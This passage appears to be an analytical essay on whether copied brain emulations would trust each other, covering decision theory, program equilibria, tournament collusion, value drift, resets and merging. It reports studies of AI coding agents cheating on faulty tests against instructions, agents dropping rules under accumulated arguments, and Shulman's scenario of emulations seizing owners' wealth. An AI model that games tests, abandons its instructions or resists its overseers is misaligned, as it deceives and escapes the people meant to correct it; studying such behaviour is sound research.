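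Whichever is true, people can't perceive genes directly, so they must be responding to something visible. Segal thinks it is likeness. She told the radio station KCRW that identical twins who had grown up apart felt closer when they met than reunited fraternal twins did, and that people are drawn to someone when they see bits of themselves in that person. B would see a great deal of herself in C. If Segal is right, copies might take to each other faster than any twins have, without needing a theory of identity. They could still come into conflict, though. *Social Support and Strain Across Close Relationships*, a study of twins, notes that relationships between twins tend to be more intense than those between other siblings, in both conflict and support.

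Twins share genes and often a childhood, but they have never been the same person or remembered an experience from the same point of view. They also had no predecessor like Ann, who cares equally about B's and C's futures and has the chance to prepare them for each other. Copies might therefore feel much closer than twins do. They might also feel that the other one was living in their place, a grievance few twins can have. The experiments suggest that close likeness makes people modestly more generous, but they don't show how copies would treat each other, because no two humans have ever been that alike.

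### What would select emulations

The first emulations would be of humans, who evolved strong feelings about children and siblings. Identical twins are natural clones, but they have probably been too rare for humans to evolve special feelings about them. So a newly forked B would have to rely on feelings she already had. She might feel towards C as she would towards a sister, a rival, or her own future self, and this might well vary from person to person.

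After that, economic competition could spread a helpful disposition, as natural selection did in the wasps. If lineages whose members help each other get more work out of each machine, their owners can afford more machines and start more copies, and each copy inherits the disposition almost perfectly. Suppose 1 percent of emulations belong to such lineages, and their numbers gain 10 percent on everyone else's with each round of copying. They become the majority after 49 rounds, which could take a few years or less if copying is cheap and quick. A recruiter who tested candidates and copied only the ones who passed could produce a helpful majority in a single round. Either process is much faster than the evolution of soldier aphids, so the psychology of the average human is a poor guide to a population of emulations that has been growing for some time.

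It is less clear what the economy would select. The wasps' genes gained directly when clones survived, but people would pay to run most emulations because their work was profitable. An employer gains when B takes over a task so that C can finish a better one, but loses when B hides C's mistakes or the two strike for a rise. Concern for copies would produce all three behaviours, so an employer might prefer workers who gave their copies' interests a weight somewhat below one, or who cared about the job and were merely polite to each other.

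## Whether copies could trust each other without caring

Copies should be very good at predicting one another, whether or not they wish each other well, and sometimes prediction is enough for trust. A woman can trust a shopkeeper to hand over the bread she has paid for even if he doesn't care about her. If prediction were also enough between copies, B and C could deal fairly with each other even if neither cared about the other's interests.

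Prediction can just as easily produce distrust, since a copy who knows that another will cheat has good reason to guard against her. But it might make self-interested copies behave well in two ways. A copy might treat her own choice as evidence of what the other is choosing, or each might inspect the other's mind and cooperate only if she likes what she finds.

### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

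Suppose B and C sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 dollars, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 dollars and the other gets nothing. They will never play again, and each cares only about her own money.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. B gets more by defecting, whatever C does. If C cooperates, B gets 5 dollars rather than 3, and if C defects, B gets 1 dollar rather than nothing. The same is true for C, so they both defect and get 1 dollar each when they could have had 3.

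That argument leaves out any connection between the two choices. Suppose B thinks C will make the same choice as she does with probability *p*. If B cooperates, she gets 3 dollars with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, an average of 3*p* dollars. If she defects, she gets 1 dollar with probability *p* and otherwise 5 dollars, an average of 5 − 4*p* dollars. Cooperating pays more on average when *p* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent.

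With a stranger, *p* might be around 50 percent, which makes cooperating worth $1.50 and defecting $3. It might be 95 percent with a copy, making cooperating worth $2.85 and defecting $1.20. Just after the fork, *p* could be 100 percent. If the software contains no randomness and the two rooms look exactly alike, B and C will think and do the same thing.

### Evidence and causes

Philosophers disagree about whether B should act on this calculation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, evidential decision theorists weigh each outcome of an act by how likely it is given that the person does the act. They accept the calculation because B's cooperating would be good evidence that C is cooperating too.

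Causal decision theorists count only what an act would bring about. C is in another room, and nothing B does can affect her. B should therefore use the same probability, *q*, that C cooperates, whichever choice B is considering. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is always worth between 1 and 2 dollars more.

Lewis (1979) defended the causal answer with copies specifically in mind. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* compares the dilemma to a puzzle in which you can take a thousand dollars that you can see. You will also get a million dollars if a reliable predictor has predicted that you will leave the thousand. The predictor could work by making a replica of you and watching what it does in the same situation, and Lewis thought the replica might be "a pattern of bits in a computer". A fellow prisoner who thinks like you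 is already a replica of a sort, so each prisoner faces this puzzle, with the other prisoner's choice serving as the prediction.

In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if the other does not take hers. On the evidential calculation, leaving the thousand is worth more if *p*, the probability that both choose alike, exceeds 50.05 percent. Two people with only a little in common might be enough alike to meet that threshold. Evidential theorists therefore don't need copies to justify cooperation when its benefit is a thousand times the temptation, but likeness matters much more with payoffs like 5, 3, 1 and 0.

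Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain the other prisoner would choose as he did. Whether he gets the million doesn't depend on what he does, so taking the thousand leaves him a thousand dollars better off. Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe, who was bound to throw a stone if he did. He called throwing his own stone "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and considered it as good as real causation for guaranteeing that things get done.

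Two copies of an evidential theorist would leave with 3 dollars each, and two copies of a causal theorist with 1 dollar each. Causal theorists can reply that each of their two copies would have got even less by cooperating. The dispute remains open, but Ann can still work out what her copies will do, because they will start out with her view, whichever it is. If she is a causal theorist, she would need to bind them before the fork. Merely resolving to cooperate would not be enough, because B would still be a causal theorist when she sat down in her room and would see no reason to keep the resolution.

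### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter (1985) argued in *Sanity and Survival* that self-interested people could cooperate without being copies if they were rational enough. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. If the dilemma likewise has one rational answer, all perfect reasoners will reach it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each would prefer that they all cooperate, so each cooperates. Hofstadter called people superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

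He tested the idea on twenty of his friends. Each made a single choice that counted against each of the other nineteen, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each would get 57 dollars if everyone cooperated and 19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and got 43 dollars each, while the six cooperators got 15. One cooperator had tossed a coin, and another said he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Copies of any one of these people would presumably have agreed with each other more than the friends did, but copies of most of them would have agreed on defecting.

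One friend, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. He assumed that the others were like him, predicted very accurately that six or seven of them would cooperate, and defected to profit from it. B could use her own mind in the same way to predict C even more accurately, and she too might see C's cooperation as a chance to profit by defecting. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had treated his final choice as if it were separate from the reasoning he shared with everyone else.

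Likeness can also spread doubt. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf invented, twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who presses it gets 100 dollars. If nobody presses, they all get 1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. Everyone does best if nobody presses, but if you feel a slight doubt, the others probably feel it too, which is a reason for more doubt, and so on until everybody presses. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". It could be worse among copies, because B wouldn't have to guess whether C shared her doubts.

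Being alike also hurts copies when they need to do different things, as with the two repairers who both went to the 60-dollar machine. Hofstadter imagined offering a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends a telegram, provided only one does. If they decide separately, their best strategy is for each to send one with a probability of one in twenty, which gives a 38 percent chance that one of them wins the money.

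### When the copies know which one they are

Hofstadter relied on all the players seeing that they were in the same situation. According to LessWrong's article on superrationality, he never published a full theory, but his reasoning was to act as though you controlled the other player's policy in symmetric games. Two forks are in a symmetric game as long as neither knows which one she is. Once either finds out, their choices may differ.

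Suppose B owns the house and wants C to help repair it. If both cooperate, B gets a benefit worth 3 dollars, but C gets only 2 because she doesn't live there. The other payoffs are as before, and each thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other will do as she does. For B, cooperating is worth 2.40 dollars and defecting 1.80. For C, cooperating is worth 1.60 and defecting 1.80. If both follow the evidential calculation, B cooperates and C defects. But B can do C's calculation as easily as her own. Once she does, she can no longer believe that C will probably match her, so she defects too.

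Often the copies won't have the same options. B may be deciding whether to report an error in her favour, while C decides whether to cover one of B's shifts. B's honesty could still be some evidence of C's, since both have Ann's character. But B already knew Ann's character from decades of memories, so one more honest act adds little evidence.

Many dealings also happen in turns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who gets help today has no selfish reason to return it tomorrow, so neither helps. Being copies doesn't solve this on the evidential view. If C has already seen B cooperate, she learns nothing more about B's choice from her own. She can have 3 dollars or 5, and evidential and causal theorists agree she should take the 5. B can foresee this, so she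 has no reason to cooperate first. Hofstadter thought you should cooperate even if everyone else's answers were already on your desk in opaque envelopes, but his reasoning doesn't apply once you have opened them.

An emulation might instead follow whatever policy she would have chosen before she knew which copy she was. Ann would want the copy who moves second to return the favour, because then both get 3 dollars rather than 1. Updateless decision theory, which Hofstadter's idea partly inspired, recommends acting on such a policy even after learning that it will cost you money. An emulation who sincerely accepted this theory could be trustworthy without any affection for her copies. But she would have to give up 2 dollars she could simply take, and it is unclear how many people would do that because of a theory.

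### Reading the other player's code

Inspection could persuade even a causal theorist to cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program to play for her, and the programs can read each other's code before they move. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise. Each player gets 3 dollars. Neither has a reason to switch to a program that defects, because the other program would no longer match hers and would defect too, leaving her with only 1 dollar. The program she submits affects what the other one does, so she doesn't need to treat her choice as evidence.

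A single extra comma would make these programs defect against each other. Emulations would fail the comparison almost immediately after the fork, as soon as C saw something that B had not. They would need a test that allowed for different memories but still detected differences in how the two would behave.

A program could predict the other's move instead of comparing the code, but the other program may be trying to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Peter Danielson, who designed players as programs that could read and run one another. If two programs each try to find out what the other will do and then do the opposite, they may loop forever and never move. Danielson wrote an approximation of a better strategy, which cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return and otherwise defects. This program cooperates with a copy of itself. He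 wrote another that also cooperates with itself but takes the 5 dollars from anyone who would cooperate regardless. A copy who cooperated unconditionally would therefore be safe with some honest-looking players but not with others.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, later proposed a way to avoid the endless circle. His program has a small chance, say 5 percent, of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on. After about 20 levels on average, one of them cooperates without running the other, and all the levels above copy that move.

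### Testing a mind that nobody can read

An emulation has no readable source code. Hanson expects people to build emulations without understanding how they work, so B could have C's complete brain state and still be unable to find C's intentions in it. But she could run a copy of C in a simulation of the choice C is about to face and see what the copy does, much as Lewis's predictor watches its replica. If the copy cooperated in all of 100 slightly different trials, B could be fairly confident that C would defect less than 3 percent of the time. If C tested B in the same way, and each cooperated only with someone who passed, neither could expect to get the 5 dollars by being the kind of person who defects.

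This would work only under quite demanding conditions. C would have to hand over her current state, not one saved last month, before she got into debt. She would also have to be unable to tell the trial from the real choice, or she could behave well only in trials. And she must not change her mind afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for any player whose intentions others can see, since they may have no reason to expect her to carry out those intentions if she would gain by dropping them. Unlike Danielson's programs, C can have second thoughts, so B would want to run the test as close as possible to the real decision, or to have C's hardware enforce her choice.

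C would also be taking a risk, because Hanson's pirates want runnable copies like the one she would be giving B. She would have to trust B a great deal to prove that B could trust her. Hanson's sealed safe might solve this if it ran the trial, reported a yes or no, and erased everything else. The tests could still be circular, because C's decision may depend on her own test of B. The trial of C would then have to include a trial of B, which would have to include another trial of C. Oesterheld's remedy could work here too, if each copy sometimes cooperated without running a test. But each level of testing would mean running another mind, and a near-subsistence worker can't afford to run twenty to settle a dispute over 5 dollars.

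How much of this is feasible depends largely on how well people come to understand brains. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) noted that engineers could design an artificial mind to be easy to understand, while an upload might have to work with a brain that nobody understands. He thought that uploads might cooperate no better than people do today, and expected perfect cooperation only from minds without self-interest, such as the members of Shulman's superorganisms.

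### Knowing the worst about each other

B would know a great deal about C without running any tests, so B's trust in C would be more accurate than other people's, and in some cases lower. Suppose Ann once added 300 dollars to an expense claim and nobody found out. C's employer thinks C's record is spotless, but B remembers filling in the form. B also remembers that Ann has never missed a loan repayment, even in the year when she could have got away with it. So B might lend C money more readily than a bank would, but be less willing than the employer to let C approve her own expenses.

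B's knowledge of what Ann did may not tell her what C will do next. Sotala cites research showing that people who are calm often overestimate how well they would control themselves in the heat of the moment. A comfortable B might sincerely predict that C would never steal from her, even though C is facing eviction, which Ann never faced. In that case B would learn more by running C's current state than by consulting her own memories. C also knows Ann's blind spots. If Ann always believed people who first admitted to a small fault, C could use the same approach to win B's trust.

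### The Southampton team

Computer tournaments provide some evidence of what players can gain by recognising their own side. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised two tournaments in which programs played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each opponent. Tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. For an anniversary tournament in 2004, the organisers added a version in which moves sometimes came out wrong, and let researchers enter as many programs as they liked.

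A team from the University of Southampton entered four groups of 28 programs in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how they worked. Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. If the opponent gave the right reply, the two cooperated for the rest of the game. Otherwise, the program defected continually. Each group also had a leader, which defected against the ordinary members while they kept cooperating, so the leader got 5 points a round and the member got nothing. One of the leaders won the tournament, with 13 percent more points than the best competing entry.

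Members who sacrificed themselves for a leader could still outscore their rivals. Rogers and his co-workers later ran simulations in which one move in ten came out wrong, with a leader and four members facing 18 rivals that used other strategies. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round and the members about 2.29, while the best rival got 2.22. Players like tit-for-tat retaliated against accidental defections and lost the benefits of cooperation, but members who had recognised each other ignored the accidents. They gained more from this than they lost to their leader. Without errors, members who sacrifice themselves generally do poorly. Copies might get a similar benefit if they were quicker than strangers to recognise an honest mistake.

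Southampton's victory also owed a lot to the number of its entries. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, note that 112 of the 223 entries came from Southampton. They had submitted a team with more than 10,000 clones, but the organisers admitted only one. By their calculation, another 100 clones would have roughly doubled their leader's score, from 96,291 to 196,291 points, and put it well ahead of Southampton's. So a copy-clade with enough members to sacrifice might beat a smaller one that was better at recognising its members.

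The Southampton programs also had to guard against impostors. They kept checking that a supposed teammate was behaving like one, and the leaders had a separate password, because a rival who learned it could have exploited all the members. In a later tournament, Slany and Kienreich suspected that two programs had mistaken their own entry for a leader and let it exploit them, but they eventually decided this was probably a coincidence. Emulations could use private memories as passwords, but anyone running a stolen copy would know them too.

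The programs had no interests to give up, and their loyalty came from the people who wrote them. So the tournament shows how much a group can gain from recognition and self-sacrifice, but gives no reason to think that being alike makes anyone willing to sacrifice. Recognition can, however, evolve without being designed. *Sophisticated IPD strategies beat simple ones* (2017) describes experiments in which researchers trained strategies by a process that made high scorers more likely to multiply, and the strategies developed a "handshake" for recognising themselves. When successful players multiply, many of their opponents are copies of them, so the ability to cooperate with one's own kind pays off, much as Hamilton's rule would suggest.

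### Language models that face themselves

Researchers can already run copies of an AI model against each other. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play 20 rounds of a game in which each player received 10 points a round and could put any of them into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally between the two players. A model that kept everything was sure of at least 10 points, but if it expected its opponent to do the same as it did, it could get 16 by contributing everything. The experimenters falsely told the models in some games that they were playing against themselves, and in others that they were playing against "another AI agent".

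The effect varied with the instructions. In the first study, three of the four models generally contributed less to a supposed copy when asked to put the common good first, and more when asked to be selfish, with differences of up to about 4 points. In the second study, which reworded the instructions and left out reminders of who the opponent was, the differences were much smaller, and two of the models mostly gave less to a supposed copy. In a third study, groups of four real copies played together. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, when asked to favour the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more when told that it faced copies, but OpenAI's GPT-4o showed no significant difference. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned that they were facing themselves, so there is little sign that they were following Hofstadter's argument.

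Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents that work in teams. In the first 14 of his 17 experiments, all the agents ran on the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so they were copies of one another. Each had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Testing a single copy alone would therefore have greatly underestimated how often the copies could cheat in a team.

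Vaid did not compare copies with strangers, so his results can't show that being copies made the cheating spread faster. The agents did not seem to give their own work special weight. All 84 copied a cheat that the experimenters presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, even after seeing a teammate get away with it. Copies share the original's resistance to temptation, so a team of them may all resist or all give in.

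A language model is a poor stand-in for an emulated person. Two instances of a model share their training but not a remembered life, and neither depends on the points it wins for a living. An experimenter can make a model selfish or public-spirited with one sentence, while Ann's wants took decades to form. The models in Long and Teplica's games also had only a name to identify the opponent, whereas B would remember being the same woman as C until the day of the fork.

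## Whether copies can be kept alike, and at what cost

If one copy trusts another because they are alike, that trust should fade as they diverge. A group that depends on likeness therefore has to slow the divergence or keep replacing the copies who have changed. Shulman thinks replacement would be well worth its cost, but Hanson doubts it.

### How two forks grow apart

Suppose B works for an insurance company, looking for reasons to refuse claims, while C helps people appeal refusals. After a year, B has met several hundred people who exaggerated their losses, and C has met several hundred who lost their savings over a missing form. Both still believe in fairness, as Ann did, but they would now disagree about many cases. B also has a boss who covered for her when she made a bad mistake. C has never met him, and if his interests clash with C's, B may well take his side.

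A questionnaire about values might not detect that last change, because B could value loyalty as much as before but now be loyal to someone else. Most of the research on people measures values, so it covers only part of the problem.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, summarise earlier studies that asked people about their values twice. The correlation between the two sets of answers averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Values probably change little in six weeks, so most of the gap between 0.75 and 1 may come from careless or inconsistent answers. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 roughly corrects for this and suggests a true correlation of about 0.75 after one to two years.

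Two forks would differ from each other more than either differs from the original. If B's and C's values each correlate at 0.75 with Ann's, and their changes are unrelated, B's values correlate at about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75) with C's. Their changes would probably be somewhat related, since the forks have the same temperament and would respond similarly to similar events. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu list migration, raising children and financial crises among the things that can change adults' values, and one fork can easily go through these without the other.

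People's strongest values are steadier. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55 across all the values, but 0.77 around the 80th percentile of importance, where the value of power over resources reached 0.92. The two values closest to loyalty, caring and dependability, were exceptions, with correlations of only 0.50. That may be partly because nearly everyone ranks them highly, which leaves little variation to track. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms lead people to act on these values however much they personally care about them. If that is right, a copy's dependability may depend more on those around her than on the saved state she came from.

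Age should help keep copies alike. Using long-running German surveys, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* that adults' values keep developing, but more slowly than young people's. Hanson expects most emulations to have a subjective age of 50 or more, so they would be past the most changeable years. But he also expects them typically to run at about a thousand times human speed, so two copies who parted one morning would each have more than two years of separate experience by the next.

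### Testing one state and replacing its copies

Shulman's remedy is to test one saved state thoroughly, start all the workers from it, and replace each with a fresh copy before her values can change much. Copying makes it possible to test for failures too rare to detect by testing one human. If 3,000 test copies each ran for a month and none turned disloyal, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that a copy's chance of turning was below 0.1 percent a month. The result would apply only to the kinds of situation they had thought of.

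Suppose each worker has a 0.1 percent chance of turning in a month, and the group has 1,000 workers who turn independently of one another. Without resets, the chance that none of them turns during a month is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. With daily resets, each worker has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of turning before she is deleted, and the chance that none of a given day's 1,000 workers turns is about 97 percent.

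The first figure covers a month, and the second covers only a day. Over thirty such days, the chance that no copy turns disloyal falls back to 37 percent. On these assumptions, daily resets therefore do not make a month without a disloyal copy more likely. They limit what a disloyal copy can do, because she has only a few hours to act before a fresh copy replaces her, and little time to find an ally. If robbing the group takes two disloyal copies, the chance that at least two have turned by the end of a month without resets is 26 percent. With daily resets, two would have to turn on the same day, and the chance of that happening at any point in the month is about 1.6 percent.

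The calculation also assumes that a copy is as likely to become disloyal on her first day as on her thirtieth. If disloyalty builds slowly from resentment, few copies would become disloyal on the first day, and daily resets would prevent most of it. If it comes from the shock of waking up as the copy due for deletion, daily resets would increase it, since they produce 30,000 such awakenings a month. Shulman's willing members would presumably not be shocked, but the tests would have to confirm that.

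Resets are also less effective when work continues from one day to the next, because copies have to leave notes for their successors. A copy who turned against the group in the afternoon could put her reasons in the notes, and she would know well how to persuade the reader, who is the person she was that morning. The group could have someone check the notes, but the same reasons might persuade a checker who is also a copy of Ann.

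### When every copy has the same weakness

The 37 and 97 percent figures depend on the copies turning for unrelated reasons. This is a strange assumption to make about copies, because an argument, bribe or software exploit that works on B may well work on all of them.

Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each month that someone finds such an argument and puts it to all 1,000 workers. The group still averages one disloyal copy a month, but now all 1,000 turn disloyal together, in about one month out of 1,000. A bank that could absorb one thief a month, but not the loss of its whole staff, might prefer copies who turn disloyal independently.

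Resetting the copies each day does little to protect them from swindlers, because each new batch has the same weakness and no memory of the day before. A swindler who fails on Monday can try a different approach on Tuesday with a worker who has never heard of him, whereas an ordinary clerk would be suspicious by the third attempt. The group can record these attempts and warn each new batch, but this makes the morning briefing longer.

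*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports experiments in which AI programming agents had a rule to follow but worked on code containing comments that argued against it. The agents broke the rule more often as the arguments accumulated, which is a reason to replace them with fresh agents frequently. They also gave up rules that conflicted with security or privacy much more readily than rules that protected either. The researchers warn that anyone able to edit the code could invent a security problem to make the agents ignore their instructions. Restarting an agent doesn't remove that weakness, because the fresh agent has the same priorities. The experiments covered only three pairs of values and three models, and a model's priorities may be much easier to exploit than a person's.

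A shared weakness is easy to repair once somebody finds it. The group can train one copy to resist the argument, test her, and copy her to have a thousand resistant workers the next morning. It can also require approval from a second, unrelated lineage for anything important. If each lineage has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being fooled each month, both will be fooled in the same month about once in a million months. But the group then relies on people who are not Ann's copies, so it can't trust them on the grounds that they are like her.

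### What a single version gives up

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that the group will innovate much less if it allows only brief copies of one central emulation. Copies who spend years on different tasks adapt to them in different ways, and those adaptations may be hard to combine in one mind. The copy who is best on average may also be much worse at each task than the best specialist.

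A generalist lawyer might handle 8 cases a day in contracts, tax or property, while each of three specialists handles 10 in her own field and 5 in the others. A specialist averages about 6.7 across the three fields, so a group that could keep only one saved state should choose the generalist. But three specialists, each working in her own field, handle 25 percent more cases than three generalists. Where a 10 percent advantage decides who faces eviction, a group of generalists would have to save a great deal on supervision to make up the difference.

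Old saved states also go out of date. Hanson makes this point in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, replying to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that rulers might use resets to keep a virtual society from changing. Hanson's emulations work in a fast-growing economy, where equipment and business relationships keep changing. He calls it "crazy expensive" to replace them with copies from generations ago, who know how to work only in a world that no longer exists. A commenter on the post, evidently Karnofsky, suggested resetting the minds but keeping selected information, such as research results. That would save written knowledge, but much of what a skilled worker knows probably can't be written down.

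Hanson notes that successful systems in biology and business often enforce shared values within one brain, team or firm, but much less across a species or a nation. He takes this as a sign that finding and removing differences in values takes a lot of resources. The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence about emulations, because no nation has been able to replace its citizens each day with copies of a single vetted person. He also suspects that extreme loyalty reduces mental agility somewhat. That would be easier to check, since anyone with emulations could test whether the most loyal candidates were also slower to adapt to new work.

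### Specialists with their own saved states

A group can partly answer Hanson's objection by keeping several saved states. It trains one copy in contracts, one in tax and one in property, tests all three, and resets each worker to the state for her field. Shulman's method doesn't require a single version, and he already allows for new snapshots after a copy has learned what a job requires. The objection therefore applies mainly to the strictest form of the scheme.

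But every new state needs testing. Suppose a group has 100,000 workers, replaces its saved state every month to keep up with the trade, and runs 3,000 test copies for a month each time. The tests then use 3 percent as much computing as the work. If the group has ten specialist states to replace, the tests use 30 percent, which could cancel the gain from specialising. A group of a million workers with ten specialities would use only 3 percent. Thorough testing is therefore easier for large copy-clades, and a small one would have to test less or specialise less.

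Replacing each state once a year would cut the cost to a twelfth. But if an uninterrupted worker gets 1 percent better each month, workers who restart from a state up to a year old will be about 5 percent behind her on average. The group might save money by testing only what the new training had changed. But someone would have to know which parts of a mind a year of training in tax law had changed, and Hanson expects brains to stay too poorly understood for that.

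Updating also lets value drift back in. The next saved state has to come from a copy who has worked long enough without a reset to learn something, which also gives her values time to change. Resetting the workers to her state will keep them like one another, but with each update they may all become less like Ann. Suppose each month's candidate has a 0.1 percent chance of having become disloyal, and tests catch nine out of ten disloyal candidates. Each update then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the entire workforce disloyal, which adds up to about 1.2 percent over ten years of monthly updates.

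Copies with different specialties also grow less alike. After ten years, the tax lawyers and the property lawyers have little in common except that they were all once Ann, so likeness gives each copy reason to trust mainly the others in its own branch.

### Merging what the copies have learned

Copies could also be joined together again. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe how surgically cutting the 200 to 250 million fibres that link the two halves of a human brain produces two minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. They propose doing the reverse, connecting two brains so densely that they become one mind with the memories of both. Between emulations on the same computer, adding such a connection would be a software problem. Sotala and Valpola also suggest that someone might copy herself and join up with the copy to do several things at once.

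B and C could then go to different jobs each morning and merge each evening, and the merged Ann would remember both days. Nobody would have to accept deletion, at least on a view of survival like Parfit's. Merging might also help with trust, because each could see whether the other was committed to their shared goal, and neither could betray the other once they were one mind.

Merging copies would be technically difficult. A brain has to learn what signals from a new partner mean, and Sotala and Valpola expect this to take months or even years when an artificial extension is attached to a living brain. Copies who parted that morning might need much less time, since their wiring would still nearly match. But nobody knows how to ensure that the merged mind would be sane. Sotala and Valpola suggest finding out through the kind of trials Shulman describes, with copies who are willing to let experimenters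 delete the failures. Developing merging as an alternative to disposable copies would therefore probably require using some.

Other difficulties would remain even if the technique worked:

- Two minds may agree only roughly. In Sotala and Valpola's example, two communists merge, study the subject further, and discover that one favours Lenin and the other Mao.
- Merging can produce new preferences that neither mind had and nobody predicted.
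- C may have promised her clients confidentiality, and she can't merge with B without breaking the promise.
- An enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join the group. An altered copy of Ann would be well suited to this.

For a group that uses resets, the most useful form of merging would be partial, copying C's knowledge of tax law into a trusted saved state but leaving out any change in her loyalties. Sotala considers something similar, in which minds share self-contained modules for particular skills, and notes that it depends on how far skills can be separated and how easy minds are to modify. He and Valpola list it as an open question whether memories can move from one mind to another without bringing values along. The insurance example suggests that separating them would be hard, because B's distrust of claimants is a change in attitude that consists partly of what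 she has learned about the tricks some of them use. If copying her knowledge also copies her attitude, merging restores the drift that the resets removed.

The number of memories could also be a problem. If 1,000 copies merged every night, the merged mind would gain 2.7 years of memories a night and hold more than three centuries' worth after four months. Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries. Merged memories might not age a mind in the same way as lived ones, but it would be risky for a group to rely on that.

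### What someone could measure

Researchers could settle much of this fairly directly with a single working emulation. They could start two copies from one saved state, give them different jobs and friends, and offer both the same choices after a day, a month and a year. A second pair, tested immediately after copying, would show how often copies disagree by chance. Some of the choices should involve betraying the other copy for money, since general questions about values could miss a change of loyalties. Offering many copies the same temptation would also show how often they give in together.

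Whether copies appear to have drifted depends on what they are compared with. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers gave language models personas with assigned values and let them talk to each other. Compared with their first two conversations, only 1.9 to 6.4 percent of the personas drifted, depending on the model. Yet the spread of values across the whole group ended up distorted relative to the assigned one. A group of emulations that compared each worker only with her own first day could miss a similar change, so it should compare her with the saved state.

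Measuring how much skill the copies retain would take a separate experiment. One copy would do a job for a year without resets, while others did the same job with daily resets, notes and an occasional new saved state. The difference in their output would show how much of the year's learning survived the resets. Researchers can already do a rough version of this with AI agents by clearing an agent's context at different intervals and tracking its work and its obedience to instructions, though that wouldn't show how fast a person's loyalties change.

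The most important factor is how fast a copy's loyalties change compared with how fast she learns. If she stays loyal for years and learns most of a job in weeks, the group can let her run for months, save a snapshot of her once she is skilled, and lose very little. But if her loyalties shift within weeks and the job takes ten years to master, the group has to choose between trustworthy workers and skilled ones.

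## How trust within groups could lead to conflict between them

Copies who trust one another can act together quickly, sometimes against outsiders. Hanson thinks rivals usually have better options than fighting. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains*, he asked why even an unfriendly AI would use its discoveries for war rather than trade. But a group can trade only while it has something to sell, and Shulman's post *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, from the same debate, describes workers who have just lost the only thing they could sell.

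### The Alices and the Bobs

Shulman's Alices are millions of copied programmers who live on a Google server farm. When a new programming language arrives, the Bobs undercut them. The Alices can no longer earn their rent, and they know that Google will soon evict them all. Shulman calls this the genocide of a tightly knit group. He asks whether they would comply, or would use politics, violence and any other means to get the money they need to keep existing.

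Retraining wouldn't save the existing Alices. Suppose the new language takes 2,000 hours to learn, at a hardware cost of $1 an hour. Retraining a million Alices would cost $2 billion, which they don't have, but an investor could train one Alice for $2,000 and copy her a million times. So even if Alice were better than Bob at the new language, copies of the newly trained Alice would displace the existing Alices, just as copies of Bob would have. Shulman expects investors to respond this way to quite modest changes in the market. Most emulations would therefore have good reason to expect eviction before long.

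Shulman argues that the capacity for violence often depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal control of capital. He concludes that emulations would probably seize the owners' wealth unless the owners could reliably make them obey, by force or by controlling what they wanted. He quotes Yudkowsky, who found it historically unrealistic that emulations would tolerate such treatment for more than a week of human time, which would feel like about nineteen years at the thousandfold speed Hanson expects.

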